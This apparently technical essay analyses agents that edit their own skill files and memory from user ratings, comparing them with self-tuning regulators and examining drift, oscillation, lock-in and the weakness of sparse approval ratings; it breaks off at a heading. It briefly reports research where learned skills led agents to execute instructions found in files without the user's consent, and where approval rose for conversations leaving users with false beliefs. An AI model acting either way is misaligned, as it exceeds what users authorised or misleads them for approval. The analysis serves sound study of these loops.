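# Stability and drift in agents that rewrite their own instructions from user ratings

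## How a deployed agent rewrites its own instructions

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model take actions as well as answer questions. The model reads a task, calls tools such as a command line or a chat channel, reads the results, and continues until it treats the task as done. The agent's behavior depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on its *instructions*, which are all the text the program gives the model before work begins. The instructions consist of a system prompt, memory notes from earlier sessions, and skill files, each a short document on how to do one kind of task.

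Some deployed agents now edit their own instructions based on how people respond to their work, without changing their weights. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, note that retraining a model after every session is far too expensive, and that training on a handful of recent interactions erodes its general abilities. Editing text costs little and takes effect immediately. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) describes a typical case. Engineers at Warp, which makes tools for software developers, complained that their code review agent left unhelpful comments. The team rewrote the prompt by hand after each failure, which helped but did not scale, and eventually traced the problem to feedback being lost at the end of each session.

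An agent that stores user feedback and acts on it is part of a loop, and the loop can go wrong even when each edit looks sensible. The agent's instructions may settle on what users want, but they may also drift, oscillate, or lock in a bad habit. Engineers who design adaptive controllers, which retune themselves while running, are familiar with all of these outcomes and have theorems about some of them. However, those theorems cover simple, often linear systems, and many of the experiments on agents replace the human rater with a simulated user or an automatic check.

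### One turn of the loop

*How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills*, by Warp's chief executive, Lloyd, describes how one correction changes the instructions of an agent that sorts bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. The agent loads its triage skill file, reads a feature request and labels it ready to implement. Lloyd disagrees, changes the label to "needs info" and comments that nobody has decided whether the feature should have a setting. Once a day, a second agent reviews the requests the triage agent has handled. It finds the changed label and the comment, and drafts a change to the skill file. After that change is merged, the triage agent uses the revised instructions for the next request.

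The second agent, the *editor*, is the model call that reads logs and feedback and writes the next version of the instructions. (Papers also call it the "evolver" or "optimizer".) If Lloyd had left the label alone, the editor would have found a task and an action in the log but no feedback. Much of any log looks like this, because users rarely give ratings in ordinary use. A missing correction might mean that the label was right or that nobody checked it.

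Chen and colleagues put the loop into one line of notation:

c(t+1) = f(c(t), H(t))

Here c(t) is the set of instructions in force at step t, f is the editor, and H(t) is the history so far, which records each past task, the agent's work on it and the resulting feedback. In their experiments, the feedback is an automatic check of success, scored 0 or 1, and c also includes the control code around the model. For a deployed agent, the feedback is a user's rating or a blank. The editor need not read all of H(t), and most editors read only a recent part of it.

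The formula does not explicitly show that the work recorded in H(t) came from a model that was reading c(t) and its predecessors. This dependence creates a loop in which the instructions shape the work, the work shapes the ratings, and the ratings shape the next instructions. The editor has no ratings for work that the agent did not do.

What an agent writes in its notes is measurably linked to its later behavior. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran scripted chats in which a user pressed a claim on the agent, then cleared the conversation and started a new one where the claim could be relevant. Another model judged that answers in the new chat relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it to its notes, compared with 35.6% where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so part of that gap may come from claims that would have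 influenced them even if unsaved.

### Who approves an edit

Deployed systems differ a good deal in how much checking the editor's draft gets before it becomes the live instructions. At Warp, a team member reviews each proposed change as they would review code. Warp's agent Buzz watches for mentions of the company on social media, recommends whether to reply, and posts a draft reply to the team's Slack channel. Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* explains that team members react with an emoji to show what they actually did and can add a note in the thread. Once a day, Buzz compares its recommendations with those reactions and opens a pull request for the team to review. The pull request proposes a change to the skill files and shows the feedback behind it and the exact lines affected.

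Early on, Buzz's editing step, f, tended to turn each complaint into a narrow rule. For example, if a user complained that a reply sounded too much like marketing, it would add a ban on mentioning pricing in the first sentence, when the lesson was closer to leading with empathy if someone is venting. The team at Warp responded by writing instructions for f itself, in a separate skill file on how to learn from feedback. The instructions are to find the cause of a complaint, ask whether it applies beyond the one case, and check it against the existing principles.

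MetaClaw, a research system, has no such reviewer (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Once enough failed tasks have accumulated, its editor writes new skills from them and adds these to a library, where they take effect immediately. The full system also retrains the model's weights while the user is away, which puts it outside the frozen-weight case, but the skill editor can run without retraining. On a benchmark of 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays, skills alone raised accuracy by up to a relative 32%. The feedback came from automatic grading, so the gain shows that the editor can learn from clear feedback, but not whether it can learn from a user's thumbs up.

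In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran MetaClaw in its skills-only mode. At the end of each session, the editor reads excerpts of the conversation and writes up to three skills, each with a name, a category, a description of when to apply it and a procedure. In later sessions, the system prompt includes at most six general skills, ten from one task category and five on common mistakes. The user in these runs was a script that sent a fixed thank-you message when a check of the system's state confirmed that the agent had done everything the user asked.

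Mao and colleagues describe a background curator in Hermes-Agent, a personal assistant from Nous Research, that rewrites entries in the user profile and the memory. But according to Nous Research's *Curator*, the curator manages only skill files. It runs about once a week when the agent is idle and archives unused skills. An option that lets a model merge and patch skills is off by default. A separate background review matters more for the loop, because it creates skills and rewrites existing ones, including skills that a person wrote by hand or pinned against deletion. The owner can require approval for these changes. Otherwise they take effect without approval, and a ledger keeps the earlier text so that the owner can undo any one of them. The agent edits the profile and the memory itself, through a memory tool.

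OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that connects to more than 20 messaging channels, stores its memory in plain Markdown files in the agent's workspace. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a file of user preferences written as directives, a file of long-term facts and decisions, and dated daily notes. A scheduled background pass, which the developers call dreaming, moves selected items from the daily notes into long-term memory and writes a diary for people to read. To be moved, an item must pass thresholds for its score, how often the agent has recalled it, and how varied the searches that retrieved it were. An item can be recalled often without the user having approved of it. Mao and colleagues report that OpenClaw can also write skill files if the user turns on a plugin.

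The designs also differ in how often an edit comes and how much it can change.

| System | When edits happen | What an edit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Warp's Buzz | Once a day | The relevant skill files, after review |
| Warp's triage guide | Once a week, as a suggested start | One companion skill file, after review |
| MetaClaw, as Wang and colleagues ran it | At the end of every session | Up to three new skills |
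| Hermes-Agent | Skill review about every ten agent turns; memory edits during work | Any skill file; memory notes up to 2,200 characters and a user profile up to 1,375 |
| OpenClaw | Scheduled sweep; notes during work | Additions, merges and replacements in long-term memory |

The triage figures come from Warp's guide *Build a self-improving agent*, which also forbids the editor from changing the shared skill that the companion file builds on. The character limits come from Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*. Hermes-Agent loads both memory files as a fixed snapshot when a session starts, so a note written during a session has no effect until the next one.

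Warp's editor can sharpen, merge or delete a principle, but MetaClaw's update rule can only add skills to the library. If an early skill is wrong, the editor can only add another that contradicts it, and the two then compete for room in the prompt. In one library that Wang and colleagues examined, 17 of the 28 skills reached the agent. Skills within each group are selected in the order they were stored, so a late correction may not reach the agent.

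### An agent that asks before acting

An agent's instructions might include a passage on when to check with its user before sending a message, changing a shared file or spending money. The wording of that passage determines a, the share of tasks on which the agent asks first, even if the passage gives no number. The user will complain if the agent asks too often, and will complain more if it asks too rarely and, for example, emails the wrong client. A rate between these extremes, a*, would satisfy the user.

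Editors can greatly change how often an agent asks for missing details. Chen and colleagues tested an agent on requests that left out necessary details, and initially it asked for them in only 4 to 6% of attempts. The rate rose to 29.8% after GEPA, an editor that rewrites a section of the system prompt, worked through 50 tasks that rewarded asking. It fell to 11.2% after 50 more tasks that included every detail and penalized needless questions. In a longer run that ended with the same two kinds of task, Meta-Harness, an editor that can change the prompt, memory, skill files and control code, raised the rate to 60.8% and then lowered it to 8.5%. These reversals reflected the change in tasks, not spontaneous drift. But the original requests still required questions, and the agent's accuracy on them fell by 13 points under GEPA.

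Skill libraries can also lead an agent either to check with the user or to act without checking. Wang and colleagues print extracts from two libraries that the same editor wrote, each from twelve conversations in which the user had asked for the action. One has the agent ask "Do you want me to create this file?" when a document contains an instruction to make one. The other has the agent turn instructions found in a file into a checklist and carry them out without checking whether the user wanted that. The two libraries served different models on different tasks, so the extracts show how much learned habits can differ but not what caused the difference.

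### Stability and three ways to miss it

A *feedback loop* is any arrangement in which the result of an action comes back and alters the next action. A thermostat is the household case: the heater warms the room, the warmer room switches the heater off, the room cools and the heater starts again. A loop is *stable* if a small disturbance stays small, and in the stronger sense that engineers usually want, if the disturbance also dies away. Open a window for a minute and a good thermostat brings the room back. (Chen and colleagues use "stability" for something else, an agent's keeping its earlier performance while it learns new tasks.)

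A one-line model makes the idea exact for the assistant. Suppose each edit closes a fixed fraction g of the gap between the current asking rate and the one the user wants:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a* − a(t))

The *gain*, g, is how far one piece of feedback moves the agent's instructions. After each edit, the remaining gap is (1 − g) times the previous gap. If a user wants questions on 20% of tasks and the agent starts by asking them on 40%, a gain of 0.5 moves the rate to 30%, 25%, 22.5% and so on towards 20%. With g = 1.5, the rate overshoots to 10%, then moves to 25% and 17.5%, still getting closer to 20%. At g = 2, it alternates between 0% and 40% indefinitely. Above 2, each swing is wider than the last until the rate hits a limit. These results hold for the formula, but an editor that rewrites paragraphs of English has no fixed g, so they only suggest what to look for in a real agent and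 don't prove how it will behave.

*Drift* is a slow change in the instructions that no feedback prompted or corrects. Suppose the user gives no feedback for two months while the editor keeps tidying the file. "Ask before writing to clients" becomes "ask before important messages", and later "use judgment with messages". The agent now asks half as often as it did before.

*Oscillation* is repeated overcorrection from one side of the right behavior to the other. For example, the agent sends an email it should have held, the user complains, and the editor writes "always ask first". After a week of questions about trivial matters, the user complains again, and the editor changes the passage to "do not ask for confirmation". That instruction stays until the agent sends another email it should have held, and the user complains again.

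*Lock-in* means settling on a worse behavior that stops producing the evidence needed to leave it. For example, after one bad email, the editor might instruct the agent to ask before every action. The user clicks "approve" each time out of habit, and the log fills with approvals. Because the agent never acts alone, the log cannot contain a case in which it acted alone and the user was pleased, which would justify loosening the rule. This loop is stable by the definition above, because small changes to the wording die away and the asking rate stays well above a*.

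## The self-tuning regulator and how far the comparison holds

In the formula for the asking rate, each edit closes a fraction of the gap between what the agent does and what the user wants. A real editor has to infer the size of that gap from earlier work and guess how strongly a change in wording will affect behavior. Control engineers have faced both unknowns since the 1950s. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that engineers at the time wanted autopilots that could adjust themselves as flying conditions changed. Work on systems disturbed by random noise later led to the *self-tuning regulator*, a controller that, while running, estimates how the system it controls behaves and recomputes its settings from that estimate.

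*On Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1973) analyzed the standard version, which was simple enough to run on a small process computer. Engineers soon tried it on paper machines, a supertanker and an ore crusher. Engineers in Lund supervised the crusher, 1,400 km away in Kiruna, over a telephone line. The crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kilowatts, according to *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2018).

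### Estimating and acting at the same time

The simplest case has one measured output, y, and one control, u. In a paper mill, y might be the deviation of the paper's thickness from its target and u a valve setting. The engineer wants y to stay as close to zero as possible. The system follows

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t+1)

Here a is the share of one step's deviation that carries over to the next, b is the strength of the control, and e is noise, a new random disturbance at each step. If the engineer knows a and b, the best control is u(t) = −(a/b) y(t), which cancels the predictable part of the next deviation and leaves y(t+1) = e(t+1). No controller can do better, because the disturbance has not yet happened when the controller acts. Engineers call this *minimum variance* control.

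Now suppose the engineer does not know a, and fixes b at a guess, b₀. The regulator keeps a running estimate of a, written â. At each step it predicts the next output, measures the real one, and corrects â in proportion to the prediction error:

â(t+1) = â(t) + K(t) [y(t+1) − b₀ u(t) − â(t) y(t)]

K(t) = y(t) / S(t), where S(t) = S(t−1) + y(t)²

This procedure is *recursive least squares*. It finds the value of a that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors over all the data so far, without storing the data. S is a running total of squared outputs, so K shrinks as data accumulate, and later prediction errors change the estimate less.

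With several unknowns, the estimate becomes a list θ̂, the data become a list φ of past outputs and controls, and a matrix P takes the place of 1/S. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, give the general form, to which the last line adds the standard update for P:

θ̂(t) = θ̂(t−1) + K(t) [y(t) − φ(t)ᵀ θ̂(t−1)]

K(t) = P(t−1) φ(t) / (λ + φ(t)ᵀ P(t−1) φ(t))

P(t) = [P(t−1) − K(t) φ(t)ᵀ P(t−1)] / λ

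The number λ sets how quickly the regulator discounts old data. At λ = 1, all data count equally, and the regulator gradually stops adapting. When λ is below 1, recent data count for more.

The regulator then computes its control from the new estimate, u(t) = −(â(t)/b₀) y(t). Acting on the current best estimate as if it were the truth is called *certainty equivalence*. The formula for u doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimate is, so given the same estimate and output, the regulator applies the same control after three observations as after three thousand.

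### A wrong estimate that regulates perfectly

Let the true values be a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and let the designer assume b₀ = 1. The control is then u(t) = −â(t) y(t), so the predicted output, u(t) + â(t) y(t), is always zero. The prediction error is therefore the output itself, and the update simplifies to

â(t+1) = â(t) + y(t) y(t+1) / S(t)

Meanwhile the real system, under this control, follows

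y(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5 â(t)) y(t) + e(t+1)

Putting the second equation into the first gives

â(t+1) = â(t) + w(t) (0.9 − 0.5 â(t)) + noise

where w(t) = y(t)²/S(t) is the newest squared output's share of the running total, a number between 0 and 1. The noise term averages zero. The estimate stops moving, on average, when the bracket is zero, at â = 1.8. In general it stops at a × b₀/b.

The estimate therefore settles at twice the true value, yet the control is u = −1.8 y, exactly the ideal −(0.9/0.5) y, because the designer's two mistakes cancel. As a description of the system, 1.8 is badly wrong. It implies that a deviation left alone would grow by 80% at every step, when it would actually shrink by 10%. The regulator's own data don't reveal this error, because the output is already pure noise.

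Whether the estimate gets to 1.8 depends on b. If d(t) is the distance of â(t) from its resting point, the same algebra gives

d(t+1) = (1 − w(t) × b/b₀) d(t) + noise

This is the formula for the asking rate again, with a gain of g = w × b/b₀. Each update shrinks the error when the gain is between 0 and 2. If b is between zero and twice b₀, the gain stays in that range for every possible w. If b is negative, the control acts in the opposite direction from the one the designer assumed, and every update increases the error. In the example, b/b₀ is 0.5, so the estimate approaches 1.8 without overshooting, apart from noise.

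When b is more than twice b₀, the result depends on how much data the regulator starts with. Take b = 3 and b₀ = 1, ignore the noise, and start with an output of 1 and an estimate that is 1 too high. With no earlier data, the first update leaves the estimate 2 too low and the second leaves it 3.4 too high, while the output goes 1, −3, −18, 184. If the regulator starts with past squared outputs that total 100, the output swings as far as −19 and then dies away. The estimate therefore reaches its resting point from every starting point only if b lies between zero and twice b₀, but outside that range it can still do so from some. Bernhardsson and Åström state the same range without deriving it, and one of their examples of the self-tuner uses a true b of 3 and an assumed b of 1.

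The false estimate causes an error when the goal changes. If the regulator has to hold the output at 10 instead of zero, its model gives u = 10 − 1.8 y, and the real system responds with y(t+1) = 5 + e(t+1). The output stays around 5, half the target, until further updates change the estimate. Holding the output at zero requires only a correct estimate of the ratio a/b, but holding it at any other level also requires a correct estimate of b.

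### What the theorems guarantee

Åström and Wittenmark proved two theorems about regulators of this kind, both assuming that the estimates converge. Under weak conditions on the system, certain correlations between successive outputs, and between outputs and controls, vanish. If the system is also linear and the model has enough terms, the regulator ends up with the minimum variance control an engineer would have computed from the true values. They found the second result somewhat surprising because the least-squares estimate is biased.

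Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, shows why the bias does no harm, using a system in which part of each disturbance carries over to the next step. When the estimate stops moving, the average of y(t) y(t+1) must be zero. Only the minimum variance setting and one that makes the loop unstable satisfy that condition. Åström compares the regulator to one with integral action, which keeps adjusting until the accumulated error stops growing. In a simulation, the control was close to the best possible after 50 steps, although the estimate was still wrong.

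Proving that the estimates converge took longer. Åström's 2018 lecture lists four conditions for one such proof. The designer must know the delay between a control and its effect, an upper limit on the system's complexity, and the sign of b. The system must also allow a controller to cancel its dynamics without sending ever larger commands.

A regulator might also perform well on average without its settings ever settling down. Kumar and Praly (1986), in *Self-Tuning and Convergence of Parameter Estimates in Minimum Variance Tracking*, call a regulator *self-optimal* if its average squared error reaches the minimum, and *self-tuning* if its control law converges to the best one. Rootzén and Sternby (1984), in *Consistency in Least Squares Estimation*, had shown that the control law converges to the desired one under Gaussian white noise, which is normally distributed and independent from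 step to step. Kumar and Praly allowed correlated noise, and for that case they still listed self-tuning with least squares as an open question. Guo and Chen later gave general conditions for it.

*Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm* (Becker, Kumar and Wei, 1985) contains the clearest proof that good regulation does not need correct estimates. Its estimator is simpler than least squares and estimates every coefficient, including b. Becker, Kumar and Wei proved that the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true values, provided that no simpler controller would do equally well. The multiple has a positive probability of differing from 1, and for some systems it almost never equals 1. But the control law uses only ratios of the estimates, so the multiple cancels and the regulator still converges to the best one, as Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) explain in *A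 Robust Adaptive Minimum Variance Controller*. A shared multiple also cancels in the worked example, where the assumed b of 1 and the estimate of 1.8 are both exactly twice the true values.

The geometry of its updates can keep this estimator from ever reaching the true values. Certainty equivalence chooses u so that the predicted output, â y + b̂ u, is zero, which makes the data vector (y, u) perpendicular to the estimate vector (â, b̂). The estimator then moves the estimate along the data vector. A perpendicular step can only lengthen the estimate, so an estimate that starts out longer than the true pair can never reach it. The true pair (0.9, 0.5) has a length of about 1.03. A regulator that starts from (2, 1), with a length of 2.24, therefore can't reach it, but it can still settle on (2.7, 1.5), which gives the right control.

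Kumar and Praly proved in *Self-Tuning Trackers* (1987) that the estimates reach the true values if the regulator has to follow a target that varies enough. This is a form of persistent excitation, which requires the data to keep varying in every direction needed to tell the unknown quantities apart. A constant target does not vary enough, but their regulator can still find the right control law without the true values.

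All of these results assume a linear system of known order and noise with specified statistical properties. Praly and colleagues call these assumptions "ideal" and ask whether small violations could lead to drastically different behavior. They had to modify the standard regulator to prove that it tolerates some violations.

### Matching the parts to an agent

A self-editing agent has a counterpart for each part of the regulator.

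| Self-tuning regulator | Self-editing agent |
|---|---|
| The system, with its unknown a and b | Users and the tasks they bring |
| The control, u | The agent's work on a task |
| The controller's settings, computed from â | The instructions |
| The rule that turns settings into control | The frozen model, which reads the instructions |
| The measured output, y | Ratings |
| The estimator | The editor |
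| The assumed strength, b₀ | The editor's guess at how much an edit will change the ratings |
| Noise, e | Differences in ratings that have nothing to do with the work |

A textbook self-tuning regulator estimates the system and then computes its settings from the estimate. Most editors turn complaints into new instructions without first estimating the system, as Warp's does when it turns emoji reactions into principles for Buzz. This difference barely weakens the comparison, because control engineers also build regulators that estimate their settings directly.

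Certainty equivalence has a close parallel in these agents. An agent whose notes contain "the client prefers short emails" will write short emails whether the note rests on one remark or fifty, unless the note records how weak the evidence was. The link that Mao and colleagues found between saved claims and later answers fits this pattern.

The theorems do not guarantee that an agent's instructions will settle, because agents do not meet the conditions. The worked example does show, however, that an estimate can be false even when performance is perfect. Its system is linear and it gets a clean measurement at every step, yet it still settles on a false estimate. Steady approval therefore cannot show that an agent's notes are true. Suppose an agent notes that a user "dislikes tables", and she approves of every report from then on. In fact, she reads on a phone, and wide tables do not fit the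 screen. The note works until she asks for a printed report, just as the regulator's false estimate works until the regulator has to hold the output at 10.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators with nearby settings, such as 1.7 and 1.8, behave almost alike. The derivation above relied on this to show that the distance d shrinks. Text has no natural distance of this kind. "Ask before emailing clients" and "never ask before emailing clients" differ by one word but call for opposite behavior. Completely rewording a skill file may also leave the agent's behavior unchanged.

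One way around this is to measure behavior instead of text. A developer can run two versions of the instructions on the same set of tasks and compare how often the agent asks. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they tracked the asking rate through GEPA's edits. But the result depends on the tasks, and an edit that doesn't change the asking rate may still change something nobody measured.

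The strength of an edit also depends on the rest of the file, the model and the task. An added sentence might have no effect for weeks, then change every answer once a task comes up that it applies to. The regulator's safe range, with b between zero and twice the assumed value, suggests that an editor would need to know the direction of an edit's effect and its size to within a factor of two. Even the direction can be uncertain. "Interrupt me only for important matters" is meant to reduce questions, but it might increase them if the model then treats more matters as important.

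Editors also have tendencies of their own. Least squares always turns the same data into the same estimate and adds nothing, whereas Buzz's editor leaned towards narrow rules. Suppose, in the asking-rate formula, that each edit closes a fraction g of the gap but also raises the asking rate by a fixed amount h, because the editor leans towards caution. The rate then settles at a* + h/g instead of a*, so the same tendency causes a larger error when feedback is weaker (smaller g). With g = 0.1 and h at two percentage points, the agent's asking rate settles 20 points too high.

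Users also change over time. A self-tuning regulator can cope with a system that changes independently of it, as Ljung and Wittenmark (1975) showed in *On a Stabilizing Property of Adaptive Regulators*. They simulated a system whose parameter a jumped between −1 and 1 every 150 steps, and set λ to 0.98 so that the regulator would discount old data. After each jump the loop was unstable for five or six steps and then recovered. The recovery depended on the outputs growing, because larger outputs carried more information about the error. Ljung and Wittenmark also proved that a self-tuning regulator keeps the average squared output bounded whether or not its estimates converge. An agent cannot rely on recovering in the same way, because a thumbs down is the same size for a clumsy sentence and a disastrous email, and a very unhappy user may stop giving ratings.

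The problem is harder still when the agent changes what users want. Suppose the agent asks questions on 40% of tasks and the user wants 20%. Each edit to the agent's instructions closes a quarter of the gap, and over the same period the user gets used to the questions and closes another quarter. The gap halves each time, and the two converge on 30%. The complaints stop, although the agent asks 50% more often than the user first wanted. The ratings alone could not distinguish this agent from one that had learned what the user wanted at the start.

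### A stability budget for agents

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (March 2026), Eslami and Yu try to extend stability theorems to AI agents. Their framework covers agents that control physical systems, such as vehicles, and sorts them into five levels by what they may change while running. At level 1 everything is fixed. At level 2 the agent has memory and adapts its controller's settings, at level 3 it switches between tools or strategies, at level 4 it rearranges its own workflow, and at level 5 it revises its goals. Under this scheme, an agent that only rewrites its memory notes would be at level 2, and one whose editor can also change its control code, as Meta-Harness can, would be at level 4.

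The analysis uses a Lyapunov function, V, which works like a measure of stored energy: it is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. The main assumption is that V falls at a rate of at least γ whenever the agent leaves its settings alone. Everything the agent changes while running uses up part of that rate. The loop is stable if

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + ln(ν₁)/T₁ + ln(ν₂)/T₂

The terms on the right are the costs of:

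- adapting settings at speed ρ
- revising goals and designs at speed η
- a total delay of τ from reasoning, tools and updates
- switching between controllers once every T₁ seconds on average
- rearranging the workflow once every T₂ seconds on average

The constants L₁, L₂ and β measure how sensitive V is to each of the first three, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the largest factors by which a single switch or rearrangement can multiply V. Eslami and Yu call the inequality a stability budget, because an agent that adapts faster or gets its information later has to switch less often. With their simulation's constants and no delay, switches must be at least 1.30 seconds apart on average if the settings stay fixed. Adapting at a speed of 0.15 raises that minimum to 1.61 seconds.

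They also prove that a simple rule can enforce the spacing. The agent changes strategy only when a score passes a threshold, and changes back only when the score passes a second threshold on the other side of zero. Because the score changes at a limited rate, the gap between the thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches. An editor could similarly require clearly stronger evidence to reverse an instruction than to keep it.

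Two simulations compare a loop within the budget with one far outside it. Each uses a linear system with two state variables and two control modes, each of which is stable on its own. In the stable run, the settings adapt at a speed of 0.15, switches are at least 4 seconds apart and the delay is 0.03 seconds. In the unstable run, the adaptation speed is 3.5, the minimum time between switches is 0.4 seconds and the delay is 0.20 seconds.

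| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate, γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin left | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The state returned to its target in the first run and diverged in the second. These results support the budget less than they appear to, because in the equations as printed, the adapting setting never enters the system it is supposed to control. The adaptation term, the largest in the unstable run's budget, therefore cannot have contributed to the divergence. Switching and delay alone would still leave a margin of −1.862. The theorem also guarantees stability only when the margin is positive; a negative margin does not prove instability. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the condition is conservative, yet they describe the sign of the margin as a reliable leading indicator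 of instability.

The assumptions behind the full budget also conflict. V must be at least proportional to the squared size of the settings, so it cannot fall to zero while the settings are fixed at a nonzero value. But the main assumption requires V to keep falling at rate γ while the settings are fixed. A simpler theorem in the same paper, for adaptation and switching without delay, avoids the conflict. Its V may also depend on the settings, but the upper and lower limits on V depend only on the physical system's distance from its target, so V can fall to zero whatever the settings are.

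Even the simpler theorem's assumption about γ is a problem for a self-editing agent, because it requires every permitted setting to bring the system back to its target without further updates. The worked regulator does not meet this requirement. With â frozen at 4, the carry-over factor is 0.9 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.1, so the output grows without limit, and only further updates can stop it. Similarly, an agent instructed never to ask before sending an email will keep sending wrong ones until someone changes the instructions. In such a loop, the edits themselves bring behavior back to the target, so no γ satisfies the assumption.

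The simulations include no language model or user. The framework has a term for ambiguity in what people tell the agent, but Eslami and Yu set it to zero. They also treat human input as coming from outside the loop, which rules out users who adapt to the agent. They note that the constants in the budget may be hard to verify for large language models.

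## What sparse approval ratings measure

A self-tuning regulator gets a new measurement at every step, and in the standard theory the noise in that measurement averages to zero. An agent that learns from its users has neither advantage. Most of its work gets no rating. The ratings it does get come from users who chose to give them, and a single rating often covers many actions. These ratings record whether the user was pleased rather than whether the work was right.

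### How often users rate

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) sampled 372 developers who had each sent more than ten requests to Google's internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers held about 6,300 conversations with it and clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Meta's chatbot lets users press on a message and choose a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages receive one.

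Visitors to a public research chatbot rated more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports a thumbs up on 2.6% of the bot's messages, a thumbs down on 2.2%, and at least one rating in 19% of conversations.

People say they rate far more often than the logs show. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, about 400 of whom answered a question on how often they used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Of those, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The survey and the logs cover different people and products, but the gap is wide enough that a developer should count the ratings in the log before relying on them.

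A missing rating is hard to interpret. For the research chatbot, paid crowdworkers judged a sample of messages that users had left unrated and found 82.5% of them good. If that sample is representative, about a sixth of all the bot's messages were poor and unrated, so at least seven in eight poor messages got no thumbs down. An editor that treated a missing rating as approval would usually be right, but it would miss most of the poor messages.

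### Who rates

Suppose users like a share s of an agent's work. They rate work they like with probability r₊ and work they dislike with probability r₋. Among the ratings, the odds of approval are then

approval odds = s/(1 − s) × r₊/r₋

Suppose users like 80% of an agent's work, but rate 0.5% of what they like and 2% of what they dislike. The agent's approval rate is then 50%. If the dissatisfied users stop complaining, so that only 0.5% of disliked work is rated, approval rises to 80% although the work is no better, and the editor cannot tell this from an improvement.

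Users' willingness to rate varies with the occasion. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often give one as they say goodbye. Written remarks are more often negative than positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 multi-turn chatbot conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Among the Google developers, about 7% of turns expressed a negative sentiment and 1% a positive one. The same work could therefore receive mostly positive thumbs ratings even when most written remarks about it are negative.

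The mix of rated conversations can also shift over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They point out that as models improve, users may have fewer basic failures to report, which would leave other kinds of conversation overrepresented in the ratings.

### How many ratings a comparison needs

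An owner wants to know whether an edit raised approval from 70% to 75%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of ratings needed for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.75, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 ratings per version. If users rate one session in a hundred, collecting those ratings takes about 125,000 sessions per version.

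Even Meta had barely enough data in one test to detect a difference between two versions of its chatbot. Each version received a million prompts, and the original earned about 1,000 hearts. The new version earned 9.7% more, which was only just significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval ran from less than 1% more hearts to almost 19% more.

For an agent with a single user, the wait is absurd.

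| User | Ratings per year | Time to collect 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| The average developer in the Google sample, rating 2% of conversations | 2 | More than 600 years |
| Ten sessions a day, rating 1% of them | 37 | 34 years |
| Ten sessions a day, rating all of them | 3,650 | Four months |

Even in the last case, the owner would have to keep each version unchanged for four months, whereas Warp's Buzz can change its skill files daily. The formula also treats every rating as independent, but one person's ratings depend on their mood and that week's tasks, so they provide less information than the same number from different people.

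An owner can reasonably settle for weaker evidence when an edit is easy to undo. But if the owner collects 20 ratings on each version and keeps the one with the higher approval, choosing at random if they tie, a version with a true approval rate of 75% beats one with 70% only about 64% of the time. Large improvements are much easier to detect, and 50 ratings per version would usually reveal a jump from 70% to 91%. A single user's ratings can therefore expose a disastrous edit, but they can't guide a long series of small refinements. The owner could ask for more ratings, though this would test the user's patience.

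### One rating for many actions

A thumbs up on a long task does not show which of the agent's actions led to it. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which goes right 98% of the time, and the user approves only if all 20 go right. The approval rate is then 66.8%. An edit that removes three quarters of the errors at one step raises the rate to 67.8%, and detecting that rise takes about 33,000 ratings per version.

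Ratings are also harder to interpret when the prompt contains many instructions. In Wang and colleagues' MetaClaw setup, the prompt could include up to 21 skills at once. A session's rating applies to all of them, including any that had no effect.

Ratings also come too early to reflect problems that users discover later. A user may approve a report on Monday and hear from a client on Friday that a figure in it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Claude data, where they treated each rating as applying to a whole conversation. They used a classifier to look for signs that the assistant had led users to believe something false, or that users had acted on its advice against their own values. Conversations with signs of false beliefs had a higher share of thumbs up than average, while those in which users had acted against their values had a much lower share. Users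 in the second group had often expressed regret in the chat. If they had felt that regret a week later, the classifier could not have found it and the rating would probably have been better.

Approval was also above average in conversations that only risked such outcomes, for example because the user let the assistant make a moral judgment or script a message to a partner. The comparison doesn't show that users would have preferred such a response to a better one, since nobody offered them the alternative.

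Users also miss simple errors. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), crowdworkers who reviewed users' ratings agreed with 79% of the dislikes but only 70% of the likes. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one.

### Learning from successes alone

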